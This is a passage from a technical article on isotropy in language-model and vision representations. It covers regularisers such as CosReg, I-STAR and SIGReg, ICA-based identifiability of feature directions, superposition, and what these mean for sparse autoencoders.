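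Like average cosine similarity, the penalty depends only on the average of the unit vectors, so CosReg targets centring, the weakest sense of isotropy.

CosReg lowered perplexity by 2.0 on a small language-modelling benchmark. It also raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by about one point for translation between English and German. But *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proved that embeddings can still degenerate under this penalty. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) found that freezing the embeddings of rare tokens during training was enough to reduce the problem, and warned that penalising every token can harm frequent words whose embeddings are already good.

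Rudman and Eickhoff later applied CosReg to representations instead of embeddings, using it on the last layer of BERT and two related models during fine-tuning. The penalty shifted the mean of the representations, mostly in a single coordinate, but their IsoScore\* was still between 0.004 and 0.007.

Contrastive training also works on cosines. It takes two versions of each input and trains the model to give them similar vectors, while pushing apart the vectors of different inputs. SimCSE, a well-known method for sentence vectors, gets its two versions by running the same sentence through the model twice with different random dropout. The usual loss for input $i$ is

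$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{s_i^+}{\tau} + \log\Big(e^{s_i^+/\tau} + \sum_{j\neq i} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}\Big),$$

where $s_i^+$ is the cosine between the two versions, $s_{ij}$ is the cosine with a different input $j$, and the temperature $\tau$ is a small constant. The first term rewards alignment of the two versions. The second rewards uniformity, meaning that different inputs spread out over all directions.

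The uniformity term goes further than CosReg. If the cosines between different inputs have mean $m$ and a small variance $v$, the logarithm of the average of $e^{s/\tau}$ is approximately

$$\frac{m}{\tau} + \frac{v}{2\tau^2}.$$

With $\tau = 0.05$, this is $20m + 200v$. The $m$ term is CosReg again. The $v$ term also penalises uneven variance, because $v$ is about $1/d_{\text{eff}}$ for centred vectors of similar length. The ideal outcome is a uniform distribution of directions over the sphere, which is rotation-symmetric but leaves the vectors' lengths free.

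*A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) applied contrastive training to the token representations of a language model. It argued that anisotropy caused the dull and repetitive text such models often produced, and it reported better text on automatic measures and in human evaluations. But the approach also included a new method for choosing each word, so the overall improvement can't be attributed to isotropy alone.

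### Penalising uneven variance directly

Rudman and Eickhoff designed I-STAR to change the variances themselves. Its penalty is

$$P = 1 - \text{IsoScore}^\star.$$

A training batch contains too few tokens to estimate a covariance matrix well, so they mix two estimates:

$$\Sigma_\zeta = (1-\zeta)\,\Sigma_{\text{batch}} + \zeta\,\Sigma_{\text{ref}}.$$

I-STAR computes the reference matrix $\Sigma_{\text{ref}}$ from 250,000 token vectors and recomputes it after every pass through the training data. IsoScore\* is the IsoScore of the mixture $\Sigma_\zeta$. Without the reference matrix, task performance fell by as much as 6 per cent. Since IsoScore does not depend on the mean or the shape of the distribution, I-STAR with a positive $\lambda$ pushes the dimensions of the representations toward equal variance and zero correlation without centring the representations. The penalty pools tokens from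 all layers, so differences between the layers' means also count as variance.

They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT (a smaller variant that shares weights between layers) and DistilBERT on nine tasks, with five random seeds each. The tasks included judging sentiment, grammaticality and whether one sentence follows from another (inference), rating the similarity of two sentences, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. They tried values of $\lambda$ from −5 to 5. Increasing isotropy tended to hurt performance and decreasing it tended to help, most clearly in question answering, similarity rating and one of the inference tasks. For ALBERT, two tasks showed no clear trend.

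With a negative $\lambda$, I-STAR beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, tied in one and lost in five. The median gain was only about 0.3 points, and many of the differences were within the variation between seeds. I-STAR also had two extra settings to tune, $\lambda$ and $\zeta$, which gave it a small advantage. The trend across values of $\lambda$ is therefore better evidence than the individual wins. It shows that making a pretrained model's representations more isotropic during a few passes of fine-tuning usually hurts performance. It does not show that a model trained to be isotropic from the start would perform worse, and Rudman and Eickhoff suggest testing I-STAR in pretraining.

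The closest test so far uses continued pretraining, in which a finished model trains further on next-token prediction. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) adapted nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to each of ten African languages. They had found that languages with less training data had higher average cosines and lower IsoScores in the last layer, so they applied either CosReg or I-STAR to that layer.

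Each penalty mainly changed the measure it was designed for. CosReg lowered the average cosine by 0.18 to 0.69 but changed IsoScore by at most 0.011, usually downward. I-STAR raised IsoScore by 0.001 to 0.029. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, the increase of 0.027 corresponds to about 110 more effective dimensions.

Neither penalty made much difference to performance. Compared with continued pretraining alone, CosReg changed a model's average benchmark score by between −0.2 and +0.4 points, and I-STAR by between −0.2 and +0.1. Meyer and Buys conclude that CosReg helps slightly in models with at least 4 billion parameters, though Qwen3-4B is an exception. The smaller models scored close to chance on the multiple-choice tasks, so their results are little evidence either way. A negative $\lambda$, which had worked best in fine-tuning, gave no benefit here.

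### Why isotropy helps similarity search

Isotropy has helped more in tasks that compare vectors by their cosines. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardising each coordinate made cosines agree better with human judgements of word similarity. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh, 2024) lists similar findings for sentence similarity, matching sentences across languages and document retrieval. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2025) found that reshaping BERT's vectors after training improved sentence similarity scores. Reshaping even brought sentence vectors built from random word vectors close to BERT's scores, so a good part of the gain comes from how cosines work rather than anything BERT has learned.

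The explanation lies in what happens after the model produces a vector. A trained classifier computes a score $w\cdot x$ with learned weights $w$. If we stretch the representations with any invertible matrix $A$, the classifier can compensate exactly:

$$(A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Ax) = w\cdot x.$$

Cosine similarity has no learned weights, so a direction with 100 times the variance of the others dominates it, whether or not that direction has anything to do with meaning. Evening out the variances fixes this problem. A trained classifier doesn't have the problem, because it can give that direction a weight of zero.

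This also explains an apparent contradiction in the I-STAR results, where lower isotropy helped models rate sentence similarity. In that task, a learned output layer predicts the rating, so the model doesn't depend on raw cosines. Whether isotropy helps seems to depend on whether training has already adapted the comparison to the task. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), whom Mickus and colleagues cite, fine-tuned models to compare sentences and found that enforcing isotropy made them worse.

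### Do clusters rule out isotropy?

Mickus and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which is that isotropy conflicts with clusters and therefore with classification. They measure clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, it takes the average distance $a$ to points with the same label and the average distance $b$ to points with the nearest other label, and computes

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

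A high clustering score requires short distances within clusters and long distances between them. They argue that isotropy requires all distances to be long, so both goals can be met only if no two points share a label. A linear classifier does best when all points with the same label collapse to a single point, which is the extreme case of clustering.

Isotropy does not in general imply long distances. Doubling every vector doubles every distance but leaves IsoScore unchanged, because IsoScore depends only on the proportions between the variances. The constraint comes instead from the cluster centres, which, as noted earlier, vary in only a few directions. Those directions account for most of the variance if the clusters are tight and far apart.

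Two equally large clusters in 768 dimensions show when this matters. Suppose their centres lie at $+m$ and $-m$ along one direction, and the points around each centre have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The variance along the line between the centres is then $1 + m^2$, and it is 1 in each of the other 767 directions. This gives

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(768+m^2)^2}{(1+m^2)^2+767}.$$

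| Two clusters in 768 dimensions | IsoScore | Silhouette score | Errors of the best linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres 6 apart, standard deviation 1 everywhere | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| Centres 60 apart, standard deviation 1 everywhere | 0.003 | 0.45 | practically none |
| Centres 2 apart, no spread along the line between them, standard deviation 1 elsewhere | 1 | 0.001 | none |

Isotropy does conflict with tight clusters, as the second row shows, but a linear classifier doesn't need tight clusters. It is almost perfect in the first row, where IsoScore is 0.91, and makes no errors in the last row, where the vectors are exactly white. Along one direction, every value in the last row is either +1 or −1, so the vectors meet a target of whiteness but not a strictly Gaussian one.

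White vectors can also carry many labels at once. If each of the 768 coordinates is independently +1 or −1, the vectors are white and a linear classifier can read all 768 binary features without error. There can even be more features than dimensions. For $F$ independent features of equal variance along random directions, the effective dimension is about

$$d_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{Fd}{F+d-1}.$$

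With 7,680 features in 768 dimensions, this is 698, which gives an IsoScore of 0.91. Many overlapping features therefore even out the variance by themselves. The variance becomes uneven again if a few features are much stronger than the rest, or if many features tend to occur together. For example, the features of Korean words are all active in Korean text, and together they can act like one very strong feature.

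Mickus and colleagues also tested their argument on sentence and word vectors, using four classification tasks. They adjusted the vectors directly by gradient descent instead of training the model that produces them. Over 1,000 steps, silhouette scores rose and IsoScores fell, with rank correlations below −0.998 between the two. Any steadily rising curve has a rank correlation near −1 with any steadily falling one, so these correlations are poor evidence of how strongly the two scores are linked. The experiments show that training for one small set of labels makes vectors less isotropic when nothing else constrains them, but not that classification requires vectors to become less isotropic. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that an isotropy penalty might be useful because it keeps vectors from adapting too closely to one set of labels.

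Most of the I-STAR tasks had only two or three labels. A classifier can separate these along one or two directions, so the pressure toward anisotropy should be greatest in such tasks. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so its classes can in principle spread over every dimension, although very unequal word frequencies work against this.

### SIGReg and the Gaussian target

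SIGReg, or sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization, targets the strictest sense of isotropy. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) introduced it as part of a method for learning representations without labels. The method, originally used on images, trains an encoder to give similar vectors to different crops of the same picture. An encoder could do this by giving every picture the same vector, a failure known as collapse, which SIGReg is meant to prevent.

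The penalty chooses a random unit direction $a$, projects a batch of $n$ vectors onto it, and tests whether the resulting numbers look like draws from a standard Gaussian:

$$T(a) = n\int w(t)\,\Big|\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\,i t\, a\cdot x_j} - e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2 dt.$$

The average over $j$ is the characteristic function of the projected batch, which determines its whole distribution, not just its mean and variance. The second term is the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian, and $w(t)$ is a fixed weighting. SIGReg averages $T(a)$ over many random directions. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, if the projection onto every direction is a standard Gaussian, the vectors follow an isotropic Gaussian. In theory, representations with a perfect score are therefore centred, white and rotation-symmetric.

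Das and Chaudhari found in November 2026 that LeJEPA doesn't reach this target. Their paper, *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, covers only vision models. In one experiment, they trained an encoder with 64-dimensional vectors on small images. The effective dimension of its vectors was 22.6 after 40 passes through the data and 40.0 after 200. The latter corresponds to an IsoScore of 0.62, well short of 1 but far above the scores below 0.18 that Rudman and colleagues measured in GPT-2 and BERT.

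One reason is that the test is weak at ordinary batch sizes. Das and Chaudhari built batches of 256 vectors that used only 48 of the 64 dimensions and adjusted them to minimise the penalty. SIGReg's test accepted all of these batches as Gaussian, and 90 per cent of those that used only 32 dimensions.

The mathematics explains why. If vectors fill $r$ of $d$ dimensions evenly and have the right total variance, the variance along a random direction is 1 on average, but it differs between directions with a variance of

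$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}.$$

For $r = 48$ and $d = 64$, this is 0.010. Estimating a variance from 256 samples has an error variance of about $2/256 \approx 0.008$, so the missing dimensions are hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Testing more directions changes neither number, but increasing the batch to 1,024 samples lowers the error variance to about 0.002. Vectors with more dimensions need larger batches. With 768 dimensions, a quarter of them empty, the two numbers are equal only when the batch reaches about 2,300 vectors.

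Random directions are also poor at detecting a privileged basis. If points fill a cube evenly, their values along each axis are uniformly distributed, with an excess kurtosis of −1.2. Along a random direction in 768 dimensions, which mixes all the coordinates, the expected excess kurtosis is only about −0.005. SIGReg can therefore give a cube almost the same score as a Gaussian ball.

The other reason is a conflict with the alignment goal. If all crops of image $i$ have vectors of length $\rho_i$, the alignment loss is proportional to $\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i$, where $D_i$ measures how much the directions of the crops disagree. For a given set of lengths, the sum is smallest when the images whose crops disagree most get the shortest vectors. Those images tend to lie between classes, so length comes to depend on direction, whereas the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian.

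Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with separate penalties for the lengths and the directions of representations, matching each to its distribution under an isotropic Gaussian. On a 100-class image benchmark, SIGReg reached 78.9 per cent accuracy. The new penalties reached 81.0 per cent, or 80.0 per cent with an added requirement that length and direction be independent. A refined version called PolarReg reached 82.4 per cent.

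The title of their paper is easy to misread, because the results count against the full Gaussian target but not against even variance. They prove that matching the lengths and directions in this way keeps every variance within $2/\sqrt d$ of 1, or 12.5 per cent for 256 dimensions. In the small-image experiment, the effective dimension also rose to about 50 out of 64, so the more accurate encoders were closer to white than LeJEPA's.

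Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, provides some evidence for the Gaussian target. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) compared SIGReg with VICReg, a penalty that encourages uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance but doesn't fix the shape of the distribution. Both improved performance on a similar number of games, but SIGReg's average improvement was larger.

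### SIGReg on text

Dinh and Vo doubt that preventing collapse is enough for language. Their July 2026 paper, *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, examines models that predict the vector of a masked word or phrase instead of assigning probabilities to the possible answers. With squared error, the best prediction is the average of the vectors of all plausible answers, which may not represent any of them. A next-token model avoids this because it gives each alternative its own probability. When Dinh and Vo trained a text encoder by vector prediction alone, the average cosine between its representations rose to nearly 1, and the encoder did no better than chance at classification.

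SIGReg would prevent such a collapse, but they argue that the vectors could still be useless. If $z$ is the vector to predict and $c$ is the context, its covariance splits into two parts:

$$\Sigma_z = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}(z\mid c)\big] + \text{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[z\mid c]\big).$$

The context can predict the second part of the variation but not the first. SIGReg constrains only the total, so Gaussian noise unrelated to the context would satisfy it perfectly. Dinh and Vo therefore expect that a text model trained with SIGReg would have well-spread vectors but perform poorly, though they didn't train one.

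Zuo, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2026) used SIGReg on text in *Asymmetric Within-Document Predictive Learning for Scientific Document Representation*, with better results than this argument would suggest. They further trained SciBERT, a BERT model for scientific papers, to predict the vector of a paper's methods section from its title and abstract, and the vector of its conclusion from its methods. The table gives scores out of 100 on three tests of finding related papers.

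| Training | Expert-judged similarity | Influential citations | Telling cited from uncited papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SciBERT) | 85.2 | 38.6 | 81.9 |
| Prediction only | 87.5 | 40.6 | 90.3 |
| Prediction and SIGReg, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 89.1 | 43.4 | 91.4 |
| Prediction and SIGReg, $\lambda = 0.0025$ | 89.7 | 44.1 | 91.2 |
| Prediction and SIGReg, $\lambda = 0.005$ | 89.9 | 44.0 | 90.4 |
| Contrastive | 90.3 | 43.8 | 92.1 |

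SIGReg helped on every test, but the best penalty strength $\lambda$ varied. Ranking papers that are already closely related benefited from a stronger penalty, perhaps because a few dominant directions had hidden small differences between them. Separating related from unrelated papers worked best with a weak penalty. As $\lambda$ grew, the variance became more even across directions, but beyond a moderate strength the vectors of related papers moved apart. Contrastive training, which also spreads vectors out, still did best on two of the three tests.

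These results don't refute Dinh and Vo, because the topic of a methods section is easier to predict from an abstract than a masked word is from its sentence, and SciBERT had already learned from ordinary word prediction. Zuo and colleagues also weakened the Gaussian target by scaling each vector to length one and each coordinate to unit variance over the batch before applying SIGReg. Independent Gaussian coordinates with very different variances would pass this version of the test, so passing it doesn't by itself rule out an outlier dimension.

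## Which kinds of isotropy hide features and which do not

White representations have equal variance in every direction, but some directions can still stand out because their distributions differ in other ways. Rotation-symmetric representations have no such directions because the distribution is the same along all of them. A penalty for uneven variance, such as I-STAR, is therefore much less of a threat to finding features than a full Gaussian target, such as SIGReg's.

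Whether isotropy hides a feature depends on whether the feature's direction is identifiable. A direction is identifiable if the distribution of the activations determines it, apart from trivial choices such as its sign, length and place in the list. Otherwise, it can't be found from the activations alone, even with unlimited data and computing power.

### What whitening leaves open

The simplest model has as many features as dimensions:

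$$x = Az.$$

Column $i$ of the square matrix $A$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is its strength on the current token. Suppose the strengths are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance matrix of the activations is then $\Sigma = AA^\top$. Whitening multiplies every activation vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which gives

$$x' = \Sigma^{-1/2}Az = Rz, \qquad RR^\top = \Sigma^{-1/2}AA^\top\Sigma^{-1/2} = I.$$

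So $R$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Whitening takes feature directions that could have any lengths and angles between them and makes them perpendicular with length one, so only their orientation is unknown. It loses no information, because multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ restores the original vectors.

In 768 dimensions, $A$ has 589,824 unknown entries. The covariance matrix supplies 295,296 numbers, and the remaining 294,528 describe the rotation. Principal component analysis can't find them because it uses only the covariance, which is the same for every rotation of white vectors.

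### How sparse features determine the rotation

Independent component analysis (ICA) finds the rotation from the rest of the distribution. A mixture of independent sources generally looks more Gaussian than the sources themselves, so ICA looks for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian. One measure of this is excess kurtosis over tokens, which is 0 for a Gaussian. For a direction $w$ of length one, Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, shows that

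$$\text{kurt}(w\cdot z) = \sum_i w_i^4\, \text{kurt}(z_i).$$

If the sources are equally heavy-tailed, this is largest when $w$ lies exactly along one of them.

Suppose two features are each active on 10 per cent of tokens, with strength $+3.16$ or $-3.16$ equally often. Each has a variance of $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ and a fourth moment of $0.1 \times 100 = 10$, so its excess kurtosis is $10 - 3 = 7$. Along a direction at an angle $\theta$ from the first feature, the excess kurtosis is $7(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$.

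| Angle from the first feature | Variance | Excess kurtosis, sparse features | Excess kurtosis, Gaussian features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 22.5° | 1 | 5.25 | 0 |
| 45° | 1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 90° (the second feature) | 1 | 7 | 0 |

The variance is the same at every angle, but the kurtosis peaks along the two feature directions. Rarer features stand out more, with an excess kurtosis of 97 if active on 1 per cent of tokens. Features that are never negative can also be found this way. One that is on at a fixed strength for 10 per cent of tokens, and off otherwise, has an excess kurtosis of 5.1 and a skewed distribution.

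With Gaussian features, the method fails completely. If $z$ is an isotropic Gaussian, so is $Qz$ for any rotation $Q$, and

$$Az = (AQ^\top)(Qz).$$

The directions in $A$ and $AQ^\top$ therefore explain the activations equally well. The data don't contain the information needed to choose between them, so a better algorithm wouldn't help.

The identifiability theorem requires only that at most one source is Gaussian. One is allowed because its direction is the only one left after ICA has found the others. The non-Gaussian sources can have any kurtosis. Forré points out that a source of the type in the example has an excess kurtosis of 0 if it is active a third of the time, although it is clearly not Gaussian. Forré also proves that the directions stay identifiable when Gaussian noise with any covariance is added to the activations, as long as no source has a Gaussian component of its own.

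This kurtosis is measured along one direction across many tokens, whereas coordinate kurtosis is measured across the coordinates of one vector. If 768 features like those in the example lie on the coordinate axes, the coordinate kurtosis is about 10, and after a random rotation it is about 3. The excess kurtosis along each feature's own direction is 7 in both cases. The rotation therefore removes the privileged basis but leaves the features just as easy for ICA to find. So the near-Gaussian coordinate kurtosis of Park and colleagues' outlier-free models is no evidence that their features are hidden.

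Exactly Gaussian activations couldn't be a sum of independent sparse features, because independent variables can add up to a Gaussian only if each of them is Gaussian (a theorem of Cramér, which Forré also proves). They could still carry information about sparse properties of the text in other ways. For example, a standard Gaussian coordinate exceeds 1.28 on 10 per cent of tokens, and the model could use values above 1.28 to mark a property. A classifier trained on labelled examples would find that coordinate, but ICA wouldn't.

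### Independent components of word embeddings

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied this two-step procedure to 300-dimensional word embeddings. They centred and whitened the embeddings, then searched for the rotation that made the coordinates least Gaussian. Many of the resulting axes had a clear meaning. For example, "ferrari" had large values on the axes for cars and Italian things, and "kurosawa" had large values on the axes for film and Japan.

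To measure how interpretable the axes were, they took the top five words on each axis and added an unrelated one. The score is higher when the unrelated word is easier to tell apart from the others. ICA scored 1.57, whitening with the principal components as axes scored 1.13, and whitening by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, as in the derivation above, scored 1.04. These three sets of vectors are all white and differ only by rotations, so the differences in score come entirely from the choice of axes. Varimax, an older method for choosing a rotation, scored 1.26.

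The axes also matched across languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on embeddings for seven languages and then used word translations to pair up the axes. They also used the aligned vectors to translate English words into five languages. On one set of embeddings, ICA translated 43.3 per cent of words correctly, both before and after each language's vectors were randomly rotated and rescaled. A method that learned a rotation between languages from known translations fell from 78.4 to 20.2 per cent after the same distortion, and principal components never exceeded 2.2 per cent. ICA's unchanged accuracy agrees with the theory, since whitening removes any invertible distortion except a rotation, and ICA then finds the rotation.

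ICA also worked on BERT's context-dependent vectors, where many axes corresponded to those of ordinary word embeddings. These embeddings are therefore far enough from Gaussian for ICA to work. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that ICA would fail on vectors with a multivariate normal distribution and can find at most as many components as there are dimensions.

However, the components aren't fully independent. In *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) measured the average of $s_i^2 s_j^2$ for pairs of components, which is 1 if they are independent. It was 1.93 for the components about dishes and beer, 2.32 for those about DNA and acids, and 0.99 for the dishes component and an unrelated one about statesmen and astronomers. Related meanings tend to occur in the same words, so the identifiability theorem applies only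 approximately. ICA still found axes with clear meanings, which suggests that moderate dependence does limited harm.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition changes the problem. If $A$ has $n$ columns in $d$ dimensions, with $n$ larger than $d$, whitening can't make the columns perpendicular because there isn't room for them. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, point out that the dot products between the whitened columns then form the matrix

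$$G = A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}A,$$

which has rank $d$ and so can't be the $n \times n$ identity matrix. If all the whitened columns have the same length, the average squared cosine between two of them is

$$\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}.$$

The earlier example with five directions spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane is already white if the features are independent with equal variance, so whitening only rescales it and the angles remain 72 and 144 degrees. For 32,000 features in 768 dimensions, the formula gives a typical cosine of 0.036, the same as for random directions. Whitening can therefore remove unevenness between directions, but not the interference that superposition causes.

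The directions may still be identifiable. Suppose two lists of directions, each with independent sources, both explain the activations. A theorem in Forré implies that if a direction in one list isn't parallel to any direction in the other, its source must be Gaussian. So if every source in both lists is non-Gaussian, the lists contain the same directions, however many there are.

Independent component analysis can allow one Gaussian source only if there are no more sources than dimensions. When there are more, *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for identifiability. Practical algorithms also have limits, and the one in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) handles at most $d(d+1)/2$ sources. In 768 dimensions that is 295,296, far more than the number of features in the usual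 SAEs for GPT-2.

Knowing the directions isn't enough to find the strengths, because $x = Az$ has infinitely many solutions when $n > d$. Sparsity makes the solution unique if at most $k$ features are active and every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent. If two different combinations of at most $k$ features gave the same vector, their difference would be a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero, which independence rules out. In the plane, any two of the five directions are linearly independent but no three are, so $k$ can only be 1. This is why that example failed when two features were active at once.

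Superposition also makes activations look more Gaussian, because each direction picks up small contributions from many features. The table shows the size of this effect for 7,680 independent features that have equal variance and lie along random directions in 768 dimensions.

| Share of tokens on which a feature is active | Features active at once | Excess kurtosis along a feature | Excess kurtosis along a random direction |
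|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 768 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 77 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 8.6 | 0.4 |

In the second row, a histogram of the activations along a random direction would look almost exactly like a bell curve, even though each feature is off 99 per cent of the time. Activations that look Gaussian along most directions may therefore contain many sparse features. The contrast between feature directions and random ones depends on how rare the features are.

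### What a sparse autoencoder needs

An SAE relies on this sparse structure but, as noted earlier, not on a privileged basis. To compensate for a rotation $Q$ of the activations, we replace $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $W_{\text{enc}}Q^\top$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ with $QW_{\text{dec}}$ and $b_{\text{pre}}$ with $Qb_{\text{pre}}$. The latents stay the same, and the error becomes

$$\lVert Qx - Q\hat x\rVert_2^2 = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2.$$

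Rotation doesn't change the lengths of the dictionary directions either, so every solution for the original activations corresponds to an equally good one for the rotated activations. Actual training may deviate slightly from this because Adam depends on the coordinate axes, and so does Gao and colleagues' step of subtracting the average of each vector's coordinates.

By the same argument, if activations were exactly rotation-symmetric, the SAE would still learn a dictionary, but any rotation of that dictionary would do equally well on the same activations. The random starting weights and the particular training sample would determine which one it learned, so the dictionary's directions wouldn't be features in the sense of properties that the data single out.

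Stretching the activations does change the objective. When we whiten the activations and then train an SAE, the reconstruction error, written in terms of the original vectors, is

$$\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \hat x)\rVert_2^2 = (x-\hat x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\hat x).$$

Whitening the activations before training an SAE weights errors along each principal component by the inverse of its variance. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1. Before whitening, losing a tenth of the variance along the first adds 10 to the squared error, while losing all of it along the second adds only 1. After whitening, these errors become 0.1 and 1, so an SAE with few latents will allocate them differently. Whitening also changes which latents the L1 penalty suppresses. The penalty sets a lone latent to zero if the component it would explain is smaller than $\lambda/2$, and rescaling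 changes which components fall below that size. Whether these changes improve the SAE is an empirical question.

Hu and colleagues argue that the original geometry isn't the natural one. The unembedding, like any trained classifier, can compensate for a stretch of the final representation, so the predictions don't determine the angles between directions. The paper proposes measuring angles with the matrix $(DD^\top)^{-1}$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, this gives the same angles as whitening.

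The argument is sound for the vector that the unembedding multiplies, but Hu and colleagues extend it to every layer. This extension fails because RMSNorm divides each vector by its length, and stretching the space, unlike rotating it, generally changes that length. The original geometry of an ordinary transformer's residual stream therefore has some effect on what the model computes, though it may not be the best geometry for finding features.

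### Recovering latent variables up to a rotation

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that LeJEPA recovers the hidden variables behind its inputs, up to a rotation, when those variables are Gaussian. This is compatible with the rule that Gaussian sources can't be recovered from single activations, because LeJEPA trains on pairs of related inputs, which supply more information.

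In their model, the world has independent Gaussian variables $z$, such as an object's position or colour. An unknown and possibly very nonlinear process turns them into an observation, such as an image. A second view of the same scene comes from slightly different variables,

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. Let $h(z)$ be the encoder's output for the observation that $z$ produces. LeJEPA makes $h(z)$ and $h(z')$ as similar as possible while keeping the outputs an isotropic Gaussian. The theorem states that the best possible encoder satisfies $h(z) = Qz$ for some rotation or reflection $Q$.

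The proof splits each output coordinate into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, with shares $w_1, w_2, \dots$ of its variance. The correlation between the two views is then

$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \cdots$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, a purely linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9 between views. If a fifth of its variance is quadratic, the correlation drops to $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.81 = 0.882$. Any nonlinear distortion makes the views less alike, so the best encoder is linear.

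The pairs are essential because a penalty on the distribution alone can't distinguish the original variables from a twisted version of them. If we rotate each point in a two-dimensional isotropic Gaussian cloud by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, the variables are twisted into a spiral, but the cloud is still exactly Gaussian, so the penalty stays the same.

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. If the variables are independent, have the same distribution in both views, and change by additive noise, the best white encoder is guaranteed to be linear only when the variables are Gaussian. This result is about the variables in the world and doesn't show that the encoder needs a Gaussian penalty. The proof of the first theorem uses only the whiteness of the outputs. In simulations with up to 2,048 variables, VICReg, which penalises only variances and correlations,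 recovered the variables as well as SIGReg did.

Recovery was less successful when the variables weren't Gaussian. For a simulated robot arm with two joints, a linear function of the joint angles explained up to 95 per cent of the variance in the encoder's output when the angles were Gaussian. When the data came from an arm carrying out tasks, it never explained more than half. The task data also violated other assumptions, such as equal correlations for both joints.

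The remaining rotation matters for interpretability. LeJEPA can undo a nonlinear scrambling, after which a linear classifier trained on labels can read each variable. ICA can separate the linear mixture that LeJEPA leaves, but only if the variables are non-Gaussian. The theorem assumes they are Gaussian, so nothing in the activations shows which directions represent position and which represent colour.

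This world also may not describe language well. Klindt and colleagues argue that important variables often combine many small influences and so tend to be Gaussian, though they acknowledge that this isn't evidence. A Gaussian seems a poor description of a property such as whether a passage is in Korean. They tested synthetic data, the robot arm and photographs, but not text. Their results also don't cover superposition. When an encoder had fewer dimensions than the world had variables, it kept some variables and dropped the rest. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did the same when their features weren't sparse.

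### Would SIGReg remove sparse features?

SIGReg's target would hide sparse features, but its test may be too weak to remove them. Das and Chaudhari found that the test accepted 256-dimensional batches with three quarters of the dimensions empty, as well as the 64-dimensional batches described earlier. They didn't test sparse features, so extending their result to those features is an inference.

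A white 768-dimensional representation could have one sparse feature along each of 768 perpendicular directions, each with an excess kurtosis of 7. As with the evenly filled cube, random directions dilute the signal, here to an expected excess kurtosis of only $7 \times 3/770 \approx 0.027$. With a batch of 256 tokens, the sampling error in the measured kurtosis of a Gaussian is about $\sqrt{24/256} \approx 0.31$, more than ten times the signal. Reducing the sampling error to the size of the signal would take about 32,000 tokens.

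A single sparse feature among Gaussian ones is even harder to detect. Banerjee and Deb (2026), in *Projection Diagnostics for Directional Asymmetry and Tail-Ratio Departure in Multivariate Data*, analysed this case for statistical tests in general. If we search $m$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the strongest kurtosis signal is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\log m}{d}\right)^2.$$

If a feature has an excess kurtosis of 7 along its own direction in 768 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions would have an excess kurtosis of about 0.002. Searching a million directions would only roughly quadruple this. Banerjee and Deb recommend also testing the coordinate axes, because a signal confined to $s$ coordinates is reduced by at most a factor of $s^2$ on one of them. If SIGReg also tested the axes, it would put strong pressure on features that lie on single coordinates, but still very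 little on features at random angles.

These calculations suggest that a model trained with SIGReg could keep most of its sparse feature directions. They don't prove it, because an effect of the penalty too weak to detect in one batch could add up over many thousands of batches. The penalty might also change which features the model learns. Comparing SAEs from language models trained with and without SIGReg would be a more direct test.

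### What remains usable if activations are Gaussian

If activations were exactly Gaussian, methods that use only the activations would fail, but methods that also use labelled examples would still work. In the earlier example, where a coordinate above 1.28 marks a property, the average activation of examples with the property is 1.95 higher along that coordinate than the average of those without it. The two averages are equal along every perpendicular direction, so the difference between them points along the coordinate that marks the property.

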